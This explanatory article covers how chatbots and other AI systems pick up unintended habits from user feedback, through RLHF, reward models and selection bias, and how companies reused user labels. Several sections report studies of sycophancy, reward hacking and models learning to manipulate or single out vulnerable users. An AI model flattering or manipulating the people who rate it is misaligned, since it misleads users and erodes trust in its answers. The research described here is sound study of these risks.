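# What AI systems learn from everyday user feedback that nobody meant to teach

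## What user feedback signals are and how they reach a model

User feedback signals are records of how people react to what a product shows them, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, an edited draft, a corrected fact, a name added to a photo, or a click on a recommended video. People do these things to use the product, but companies also train machine-learning models on the records, and the models can learn abilities, habits or facts that neither the users nor the feature's designers intended. Search engines and recommender systems have long trained on clicks. Chatbots are also trained on user feedback, but a chatbot's model uses one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for many different tasks, so a reaction to a recipe can in principle change the answer to a medical question.

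### From a correction to a new model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a database command to delete inactive accounts, and the chatbot writes one that would delete every account. The user notices, replies that only the inactive accounts should be deleted, gets a better command and moves on. They may also click the thumbs-down under the first answer.

The product writes all of this into a deployment log, the stored record of what users and the system said and did. Whether the log may be used for training depends on the account and its settings. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a help page updated in March 2026, OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business accounts by default. When someone presses either thumb under an answer from one of Anthropic's Claude models, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation,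 which may be more than the user expects.

Developers then filter the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage in unusual detail for the chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta has far more traffic than it can train on. Its engineers first remove conversations that fail privacy and safety rules, then prune near-duplicates, then adjust the mix so that at least 10% of the samples are opening turns and no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. These rules are sensible, and each one changes which users' reactions the model learns from.

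Somebody still has to label the complaints that survive the filters. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, tried this by hand on 300 public chatbot conversations, of which 223 were usable. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them and sorted these into five types: rephrasing the request, correcting an error, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. Praise, which doesn't get the user a better answer as a correction does, came up nine times. They then had a language model do the same labeling. It marked 134 passages, only 58 of which matched the human labels. They judged many of the mismatches debatable and used the method on a million conversations anyway, which yielded about 174,000 examples. Training data labeled this way contains a lot of error.

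Some feedback applies only to the user who gave it. One user who asks for a pasta recipe may then say it should be vegan, but the next may want bacon. Without a filter, a model trained on such feedback learns to apply one user's preference to everyone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model decide whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, as the database complaint would. The model judged that 47.9% of the feedback should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the verdicts checked.

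Developers can then train a model on the labelled conversation in several ways. The most direct is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on answers that users accepted. When a user has rephrased a request, developers can train on a pair of answers, with the first marked as worse and the later one as better. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs no labels. The researchers run the model again with the user's complaint added to its input, then train the original model towards the responses that the complaint made more probable. Developers can also train a reward model, which predicts how people will judge an output, and use its scores to guide further training. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 with feedback similar to the database complaint. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged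 as not factual, gathered further labelled comparisons, and trained its reward models on those.

Each training run produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model's weights, and the developer has to pick one to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Staff test many small changes separately and merge them into one candidate. They check the candidate on maths, coding, chat and safety, and try it by hand. They then run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The same sort of signal can therefore be used both to train the model and to approve it for release, so a fault that pleases people in the moment can get past both steps.

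Users' interactions with the released model are logged in turn, creating a feedback loop in which the model's outputs shape the behaviour on which its successor trains. Developers have a reason to train on recent traffic. Nie and colleagues compared a checkpoint trained on prompts from the latest model's traffic with a matching one trained on prompts from older versions. The newer prompts raised activity among engaged users by 10.6%.

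### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which such a model completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is responsible for much of the change from this kind of model to an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They then show people two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method uses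 comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

The usual reward model follows a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected answers, and $r$ is the score. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If one scores a point higher, it predicts that people choose that answer 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P$ over all of them. Only differences in score matter, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt does not change the predictions. That is why the textbook *From Approximation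 to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and warns against treating it as an absolute measuring device.

In the reinforcement stage, the model under training goes by the name of the policy, written $\pi$, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A common form of the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

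The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference version of itself, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. If the penalty is too weak, the policy learns to produce text that the reward model overrates. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

Ordinary product feedback does not fit the comparison formula very well, because a user who clicks a thumb has seen only one answer, and the record holds either a click or nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict whether a user will click the thumb for a single answer. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels out the prompt's effect, but that effect remains when the model scores a single answer. Romantic role-play and image requests, for instance, drew quite different proportions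 of positive and negative reactions, so the model could predict well from the kind of conversation alone, regardless of the answer's quality. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up at the end of a chat, amid thanks and goodbyes, rather than to useful clarifying questions earlier on. In the end, the team used these predictions only as an extra score for picking training examples, and kept paid annotators' preferences as the main reward.

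### Paid annotators and users

Annotators are expensive. Lambert describes a fairly small contract as costing around $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks, with the early weeks spent largely on calibration. The developer gets people who follow written instructions and compare answers the developer has chosen, but their labels are still opinions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under time pressure, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

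Users cost far less per judgement than annotators and number in the millions. They also know what they wanted, which an annotator has to guess, so their complaints give a model information it lacks. In their 2026 experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to repair faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the complaint raised the share of repaired answers from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Those figures are uncertain because the automatic grader agreed only weakly with human checks on this material. The grader was much more reliable on errors that the researchers had planted and knew how to fix, and there the complaint raised the share from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

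Few users react to a chatbot's answers, and those who do are self-selected. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot received a heart. Users who react see the finished answer but none of the alternatives, and they often have no way to check it. They also judge it on the spot, so they may give a thumbs-up to a database command that looks fine but loses someone's records months later.

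### The types of signal

Explicit feedback is a reaction that a user gives as a judgement, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from behaviour, such as keeping a suggested sentence or asking the same question again. The mix differs by product. Search and recommendation systems rely mainly on clicks on results, but such clicks are rare in chat, and asking for ratings too often can annoy people. Researchers are therefore interested in more unusual signals. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tests mouse movements and eye tracking.

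| Signal | What it is for in the product | What else it can record |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (thumbs, stars, a choice between two answers); explicit | Reporting a good or bad result | Agreement with the answer, liking for its tone, mood at that point in the chat |
| Reactions (hearts, emojis); explicit | A social gesture, as between friends | Warmth, the topic, the end of a conversation |
| Edits to drafts or code; implicit | Getting a usable text | Personal style, an employer's conventions, how closely the user read the rest |
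| Corrections (explicit) and rephrasings (implicit) | Getting the right answer | The user's beliefs, including false ones; private facts; individual taste |
| Labels (photo tags, spam reports); explicit | Sorting and finding things | Who and what appears in the material, and the labeller's own categories |
| Clicks; implicit | Opening an item | Which items the system displayed, and how prominently |
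| Retention (carrying on, coming back); implicit | Nothing for the user; the company measures success by it | Habit, loneliness, an unfinished task |

A training algorithm receives the signal without the reason behind it. A user may give a thumbs-down because the command was dangerous, because the tone was curt or because they were having a bad day, and the log stores the same value each time. Written messages contain more information but can be hard to interpret. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes the feedback in conversation logs as "often implicit, composite, and noisy". For example, a single message can correct one thing, approve another and ask for a third.

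### Three meanings of "unintended"

Sometimes nobody collected the signal for training. A person names the faces in a photo album to find the pictures later, and years afterwards an engineer realises that the album is a labelled dataset. In other cases the company collected the signal to train a different feature, as when corrections meant for a keyboard's spell-checker end up in a writing assistant. And sometimes the company deliberately built the signal into the reward, but the model also learned something the company didn't intend. For example, a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped make an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

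In most documented cases involving chatbots, the developer planned the training but not what the model learned from it, partly because published policies already provide for such training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists what users provide as part of one of its three primary sources of information, so conversations on an ordinary ChatGPT account may become training data, whatever the user intended. This affects the remedy. When a company reuses photo tags or spelling corrections, the dispute is largely about permission, and clear notice and a real choice would do much to resolve it. Notice and choice would not have made GPT-4o less flattering, because that problem required someone to test for flattery.

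### Capability, tendency and knowledge

A capability is something a system can do when asked or when it has reason to. A tendency is how often the system does something it can already do. Knowledge here means only the facts a model can reproduce without being given them.

Tendencies are the easiest to measure, by running the old and new checkpoints on the same prompts and counting how often a behaviour appears. Nie and colleagues found that the average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The model already used emojis, so this was a change in tendency rather than a new ability. The team had stripped emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so the reward could not have favoured them directly. They attributed the rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

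A change in capability needs stronger evidence, because a model can fail a test that it is able to pass. To show a gain, a tester has to give the old checkpoint clear instructions, worked examples and repeated attempts, and find that it still fails where the new one succeeds. Losses need the same care. The seventh version of Meta's character model scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark, while the Llama model it started from scored 68.0%. Some of that drop may be lost ability, but a habit of short, chatty answers could also lower the score. That version also predates the product's public launch, so feedback from the general public can hardly be the main cause.

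The clearest test of whether a model learned knowledge from feedback uses a fact that appears only in that feedback, such as a user's correction of an office manager's name. The tester asks the model for the name with search and memory features switched off, then asks a comparison model trained without that conversation.

There is some reason to expect feedback to change a model's tendencies most. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capabilities. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that fine-tuning can modify behaviour while the underlying model's capabilities remain latent. The same report shows how hard it can be to tell changes in tendencies from changes in abilities. OpenAI's work on false answers, which drew on ones users had flagged, raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to about 60%,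 from 30% for an earlier version. The score doesn't show whether the model gained facts or stopped repeating falsehoods it could already have avoided. Changes in tendencies and abilities can both accumulate over successive updates, whether or not anyone measures them, and this is called capability drift.

### Kinds of evidence

Controlled laboratory experiments give the strongest evidence about cause. Researchers can train two copies of a model that differ only in the feedback, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the feedback. To get this control, they usually have to simulate users and apply stronger training pressure than a product would. An A/B test randomly assigns real users to different versions of a product, but it covers only what the company chose to measure while the test ran (a week, in the case of Meta's characters). If the new version contains six changes, the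 test shows only their combined effect.

Conversation logs record what people say and click at a scale no laboratory can match, but someone has to train a model on them to find out what it would learn. Recommender systems offer a longer record of feedback loops. Because they choose among existing items and chatbots compose text, any lesson for chatbots needs a separate argument. Histories of reused labels can establish from documents that a company moved data from one purpose to another, though they seldom include measurements of the model before and after. Theory can prove that a side effect must follow from certain assumptions, without estimating how often real products meet them.

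Company post-mortems are written by the only people with access to the training data, the discarded checkpoints and the internal debate. But the company has a stake in how it explains the problem, writes after the damage is done, and may not know the cause either. OpenAI had all the records and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift in GPT-4o.

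## Why training on one signal changes other behaviour: the theory

The usual goal in reinforcement learning from human feedback sets a high average score against a penalty for drifting from a reference model. On paper, where a policy can take any shape and nobody has to train a network, that trade-off has an exact solution. Fix one prompt. Write $p_0(y)$ for the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ for the answer's score, and $b$ for the strength of training, which is 1 divided by the penalty weight $\beta$. The best policy is

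$$p_b(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{b\,r(y)}}{Z_b},\qquad Z_b=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{b\,r(y)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and dividing by $Z_b$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. For any candidate policy $q$, the objective works out as

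$$\frac{1}{b}\log Z_b-\frac{1}{b}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p_b\big)$$

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second term subtracts a measure of how far $q$ is from $p_b$, which is zero only when $q$ and $p_b$ are identical.

Now pick any trait $f(y)$ of an answer, such as its length, or a 1 if it agrees with the user and a 0 if it doesn't. Its average under the trained policy is $\sum_y f(y)\,p_0(y)\,e^{b\,r(y)}$ divided by $Z_b$. To see what slightly stronger training does, differentiate with respect to $b$. The exponential brings down a factor of $r$ in both the sum and $Z_b$, and the quotient rule gives

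$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_b[f]=\mathbb{E}_b[f\,r]-\mathbb{E}_b[f]\,\mathbb{E}_b[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_b(f,r)$$

This is the covariance between the trait and the score across the current policy's answers. If answers with more of the trait tend to score higher, training produces more of the trait, even if nobody has named it, measured it or deliberately rewarded it.

### A small gap in score

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a prompt agree with the user. Agreeing answers score 0.6 and the others 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people with this 0.1 difference in scores pick the agreeing answer only about 52.5% of the time. But at $b=10$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{10\times 0.1}=e$, from 0.67 to 1.81, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 40% to about 64%. At $b=20$, it rises to 83%.

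Rewarding agreement can also increase other traits that are more common in agreeing answers. Suppose half of the agreeing answers open with a compliment, compared with a fifth of the others, and the compliment itself has no effect on the score. At $b=10$, the share of answers with a compliment still rises from 32% to 39%. Removing the compliments before scoring, as Nie and colleagues did with emojis, wouldn't change this, because the score depends on agreement. The same indirect effect could have contributed to the rise in emojis they saw.

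For a yes-or-no trait with share $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average score between answers with the trait and those without it. The share therefore can't change if the trait appears in every answer or in none, and it changes slowly at first if the trait is rare. At $b=10$, for example, agreement that starts at 1% ends at only 2.7%.

### Sycophancy and a proposed correction

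*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same covariance rule and applies it to prompts in which the user implies something false. Under light training, answers that endorse the false belief become more common if they score higher on average than answers that correct it. The exact condition is that the average of $e^{b\,r}$ is higher among endorsing answers than among correcting ones. Under heavy training, a few very high scores can dominate that average, so comparing average scores can give the wrong prediction.

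In a numerical version of their counterexample, every agreeing answer scores 1, 99% of corrections score 0, and the remaining 1% are brilliant and score 3. Agreement starts at 40%, rises to about 60% at $b=1$, and falls to about 14% at $b=3$, where brilliant corrections make up most of the answers. A developer who checked only a lightly trained version would wrongly predict that further training increases agreement.

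The gap in score between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the comparisons between the two that trained the reward model. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in mean score equals the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. This average can be negative even if people prefer agreement in most pairs, because they might prefer it only mildly in those and firmly reject the agreeing answer in a few others. If their choices don't fit the formula, then to ensure that agreeing answers score higher on average, the average log-odds has to exceed a margin that grows with the reward model's error.

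Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to favour the answer that shares it. They did not test this. If they are right, product feedback is especially prone to the bias, because the person who rates an answer is nearly always the person who asked the question.

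Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{b\,r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty is exactly 0.1 and agreement stays at 40%. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, the corrected policy is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The correction doesn't remove sycophancy that the reference model already had. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, because training against a faulty detector rewards the sycophancy it misses. The paper proves that the correction is optimal but does not test it.

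The paper does test the prediction about whether selecting for reward makes answers more or less sycophantic. For each of a large set of factual questions with a misleading hint from the user, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then let a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more candidates made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This result supports the mechanism, but the 30–40% figure is weaker evidence about products, because the 128 answers were generated under instructions to agree or correct, and a chatbot might not give them unprompted.

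### What reweighting leaves out

An answer with zero probability under $p_0$ has zero probability under $p_b$, whatever its score. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability, so in theory a high enough score can make almost any answer likely. At $b=10$, an answer that starts out a million times less common than another needs a score about 1.4 points higher to become equally likely. In practice, training can only reward answers it samples, and a run that samples a few thousand will probably never produce one this rare. The formula describes the result of training with unlimited sampling. Whether a real run reaches that result depends on exploration, meaning how widely it samples.

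The effect also builds up over repeated rounds. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference and the scores stay the same, the strengths add up, so ten rounds at $b=10$ are equivalent to one at $b=100$. In the agreement example, that raises the share from 40% to over 99.9%. The penalty limits how far the model drifts in each round, but not in total. Each round also samples from the latest model, so answers that were once too rare to appear can start to appear and earn rewards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that a safety-trained model learned harmful behaviour from simulated users within a few such rounds.

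The derivation also treats each prompt separately, although a real model shares its weights across all of them. If a developer rewards warmth in conversations about break-ups, we can't predict from the covariance on those prompts how far the warmth will spread to answers about tax. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of this spread, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated contexts.

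### Bringing abilities out or creating them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only reweights what it can already do. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) say that training elicits a capability if it makes more reliable something the model could already produce within a realistic number of attempts, and creates one if the model could not do so before. Most of the evidence on this question comes from mathematics and puzzles, where a program checks the answer, so it bears on user feedback only by analogy.

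The case for elicitation rests on experiments that give the untrained model more attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises an influential 2025 result by Yue and colleagues, who found that trained models do much better on the first attempt, but the models they started from often catch up when allowed many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small, clear example with 29 school-level maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and single random attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time. Some of those successes may be luck, since Qu warns that enough guesses will eventually hit a simple numerical answer, but a success rate of nearly one in four suggests the model already had the ability.

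Evidence for creation comes mainly from tasks that combine skills. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, without seeing $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught it the combination, which it carried over to new settings. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could then handle more numbers than they had trained on, and new arrangements of the calculation.

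*Select and Improve* (2026) points the other way. Its models practised chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Models that had already seen some two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts, but models that knew every individual step and had seen no chains did not improve at all. Qu's own experiments suggest why such results differ. Models that could perform every step sometimes failed to improve because no complete solution came up during training, and a modest number of worked combinations fixed this. The outcome depends so much on the starting model that a general yes or no isn't very informative.

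Whether a result counts as elicitation also depends on the definition. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) challenges the elicitation view with a model that produced a target quotation about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. By Li and Liu's definition this is probably elicitation, since something the model does once in 200 attempts was already within its reach. They accept that reinforcement learning can play a part in creating abilities, but attribute those abilities to the search, tools or new information that come with it.

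*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, improving much on the starting model can require exponentially many reward checks in the worst case. However, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, covers work in which long training with periodic resets produced strategies absent from the starting model.

User ratings look much more like the conditions for elicitation. A user gives a single thumbs-up to a whole answer that the model could already give, with no credit for partial progress. Edits and corrections can do more because they contain text from outside the model. Li and Liu point out that fine-tuning on such examples can teach behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself. If this carries over to products, ratings should mostly change how often a model does things it can already do, while corrections are more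 likely to teach it new knowledge. A change in frequency can be just as serious for users. If manipulative replies went from one answer in 10,000 to one in two, they would be new to most of the people reading them.

### How an added reward dilutes the others

Developers usually train on several rewards at once, and adding one can weaken the rest. This dilution requires something that holds the total fixed, such as weights that must sum to 1, a limited amount of training, or an algorithm that rescales the combined score. It does not follow from the exponential formula alone. If a new reward is statistically independent of the old one and the developer adds it without changing $b$, the average of the old reward is the same as it would have been without the new one.

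Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, rescales rewards. It samples several answers to a prompt, measures how far each one's score is from the group average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a developer adds a second, independent reward with the same spread as the first. The standard deviation of the sum grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the first reward's push on the model falls to 71% of what it was. If the new reward has three times the spread, the push falls to 32%. *CorrGRPO* (2026) analyses how one large-scale reward can dominate the divisor and shrink the whole update, even though the rewards' relative weights stay the same. *GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each reward separately before adding them, which stops a large-scale reward from dominating. But the method then rescales the sum to stop it growing with the number of rewards,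 so with four independent rewards, each has half the push it would have had alone.

Meta's experiments with heart reactions show something like dilution in practice. Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and added a reward for predicted hearts, weighted at 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell, and fell further at the higher weight. This would not be expected from the covariance rule, because the team found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated. They attributed the loss to a limited "optimization budget" that the rewards had to share. Another possibility is that the correlation held for typical answers but not for those with the highest predicted hearts. Safety scores also fell, but the covariance could explain that without dilution, because hearts and safety were negatively correlated.

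### Who reacts, and to what

A reward model can learn only from reactions that people bother to give. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write this as

$$Y=Y^{*}\cdot T$$

where $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user likes the answer, $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it, and $Y$ is 1 if the log records a reaction such as copying the text. A zero in the log may mean that the user disliked the answer or that they liked it and moved on.

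Suppose 80% of people like a factual answer and 1% of those click a heart, while 60% like an affectionate goodbye and 5% of those click. The factual answer gets hearts 0.8% of the time and the goodbye 3%. A model that accurately predicts hearts will score the goodbye almost four times as high, even though fewer people like it. Han and colleagues found a similar problem with refusals. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when it is correct, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals.

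Selection also affects which users the feedback represents. If a tenth of users react ten times as often as everyone else, they supply more than half of all reactions, and the model learns mainly from their tastes. Selection can greatly distort estimates of quality. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose share of good answers was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction.

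None of this matters if every answer to a prompt has the same chance of drawing a reaction from someone who likes it, and if the people who react have the same tastes as those who don't. The reaction rate is then the true approval rate multiplied by a constant, so the ranking of answers stays the same, although the gaps between them shrink and training has a weaker effect. When the chances differ, developers can try to correct for this. One old method, post-stratification, estimates quality within groups of similar interactions and then averages the groups, weighted by their true sizes. It assumes that within each group, users who don't react resemble those who do.

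Wang and colleagues instead train one model to estimate whether users like an answer and another to estimate whether they will act. They prove that the result is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but that condition is hard to meet. If 80% of users like an answer and 1% of those click, it gets the same number of clicks as if 1% liked it and 80% of those clicked, so clicks alone can't distinguish the two cases. Their experiments simulated missing reactions in datasets where they already knew the true preferences, but a company with only its own logs can't check its estimates this way.

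### The incentive to influence the rater

A system can get a better score by giving a better answer or by changing the person who does the scoring. In this literature, an incentive means only that some behaviour would raise the score, so a model can have an incentive without wanting or planning anything.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one a system shows him earns −100 points but makes him enjoy them, so each later one earns +100, and the system's total is positive by the third step. They prove a general version for a simplified case with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best available without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy will cause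 the change.

Having a system consider only short-term reward removes this incentive when influencing users lowers reward now and raises it later. But it leaves other incentives in place, or even creates them. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust afterwards, so a system that counts only the next click has a stronger incentive to use it. Chatbot training has a similar problem. People judge an answer after reading it, so flattery, a confident tone or a convenient omission can raise the score within a single reply.

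An incentive can also exist without affecting what a model learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small prediction task in which a wrong guess now made later guesses easier. Ordinary training did not teach this strategy, because it adjusted each guess only for its immediate error. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best. Many learners began to guess wrong, because the outer loop selected for performance over many steps, which included the delayed benefit. By the same logic, a company that trains only on immediate reactions but chooses which version to release by how many users return could select for influence over users that no training step rewarded.

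The incentive to influence the judgement disappears when nothing the system does can change it, as when a program checks a sum. The incentive has no effect if influencing the judgement loses more reward than it gains over the period that counts, or if training never samples the behaviour. If independent annotators judge the answers, the system can't gain reward by slowly changing a user's tastes, though an answer can still mislead the annotator who reads it. Only a few users need to be susceptible. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to single out the 2% of users who were vulnerable.

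Proposed fixes have had mixed results. Krueger and colleagues moved learners between separate environments so that none could be rewarded for its earlier influence, which worked in their small tests but failed in a simulated recommender system. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) removes the incentive by not counting rewards that come through changes in the user's preferences, but a system trained this way can still change those preferences by accident. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person's preferences should count. Each either allowed influence the person might not want or was so cautious that, in many of their examples, the best policy was to do nothing.

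## Labels and corrections from users that trained other products

Labels and corrections can give a system information that ratings don't. Companies have used hashtags, repeated voice commands and names attached to faces to build abilities that had little to do with the features that collected the data. In the best-documented cases, the company planned the reuse but users didn't expect it. Planned reuse is probably overrepresented in the record, because companies publish papers about intentional projects, while an accidental transfer of ability may go unnoticed.

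### reCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, traditionally by asking visitors to type distorted letters. When Carnegie Mellon University announced reCAPTCHA in 2007, Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist there, estimated that this typing wasted more than 150,000 hours a day. reCAPTCHA replaced the random letters with words from scanned books and newspapers that text-recognition software had failed to read.

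*reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that showed each visitor two words. The system had the answer to one, the control word, and used it to check that the visitor was human. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, their answer for the other word counted as one vote on how to read it. Guesses by two text-recognition programs counted as half a vote each, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to win. Two people who agreed with one of the programs were therefore enough, and about 68% of words needed only two human answers. If three people agreed on a reading that neither program had guessed, the word became a control word for later visitors.

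reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of the words right on 50 *New York Times* articles printed between 1860 and 1970, compared with 83.5% for standard software. It made 216 errors, while the professional transcripts used for comparison contained 189 before the researchers corrected them. In the system's first year, visitors deciphered 440 million words, enough to complete about 17,600 books, because only about a quarter of the words in each book needed a human reader.

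At this stage the visitors' answers were the product, so nobody needed to train a model on them. Von Ahn's team had planned this use from the start and publicised it. Some visitors knew, and the researchers thought this partly explained why people complained less about reCAPTCHA than about other tests. But Yong (2008) wrote in *Using our powers for good* that most of the millions of people taking part were completely unaware that they were transcribing books.

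Von Ahn and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that a similar method could label images. Google bought the service in September 2009, according to EduTech Wiki's *reCaptcha* (2013), and later asked visitors to pick out objects such as street signs in photographs. Google said publicly that the answers helped annotate images and build machine-learning datasets. An article from Harvard describes another version, in which visitors tick a box and the test mostly tracks how the cursor approaches it.

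### Instagram hashtags

People add hashtags to photos on Instagram so that others can find them. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook, which owns Instagram, used those hashtags as free labels. They trained image-recognition networks to predict up to 17,000 different hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public photos. They did little cleaning beyond merging tags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos.

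They then replaced the part of the network that predicted hashtags and continued training on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million hand-labelled images in 1,000 categories. The best network identified 85.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 79.8% for the same kind of network trained without the Instagram photos. Most of this ability came from the hashtag stage. When the team kept a network's weights fixed after that stage and trained only a simple classifier on top, accuracy still reached 83.6%.

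Individual hashtags make poor labels. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022), a later study of the same approach, notes that #cat describes a picture but #repost does not, and that users leave out much of what a photo shows. It still builds on hashtag training. Mahajan and colleagues had already found that the errors largely cancel out across a billion photos. When they replaced a quarter of the hashtags with random ones, accuracy fell by only about 2%.

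The researchers wanted better image recognition and got it, although they called it remarkable that the method "works at all". The 85.4% result came from 940 million photos with about 1,500 of the users' hashtags, which the team had picked to match ImageNet's categories.

The training also had an unintended effect. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to locate points on the human body, such as elbows and knees, a network first trained on hashtags scored 65.3%, slightly lower than the 67.0% for one first trained on ImageNet. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that hashtag training may improve a network's ability to recognise objects while weakening its ability to locate them. The result fits the labels, because a hashtag names something in a photo without marking where it is.

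### Facebook photos and DeepFace

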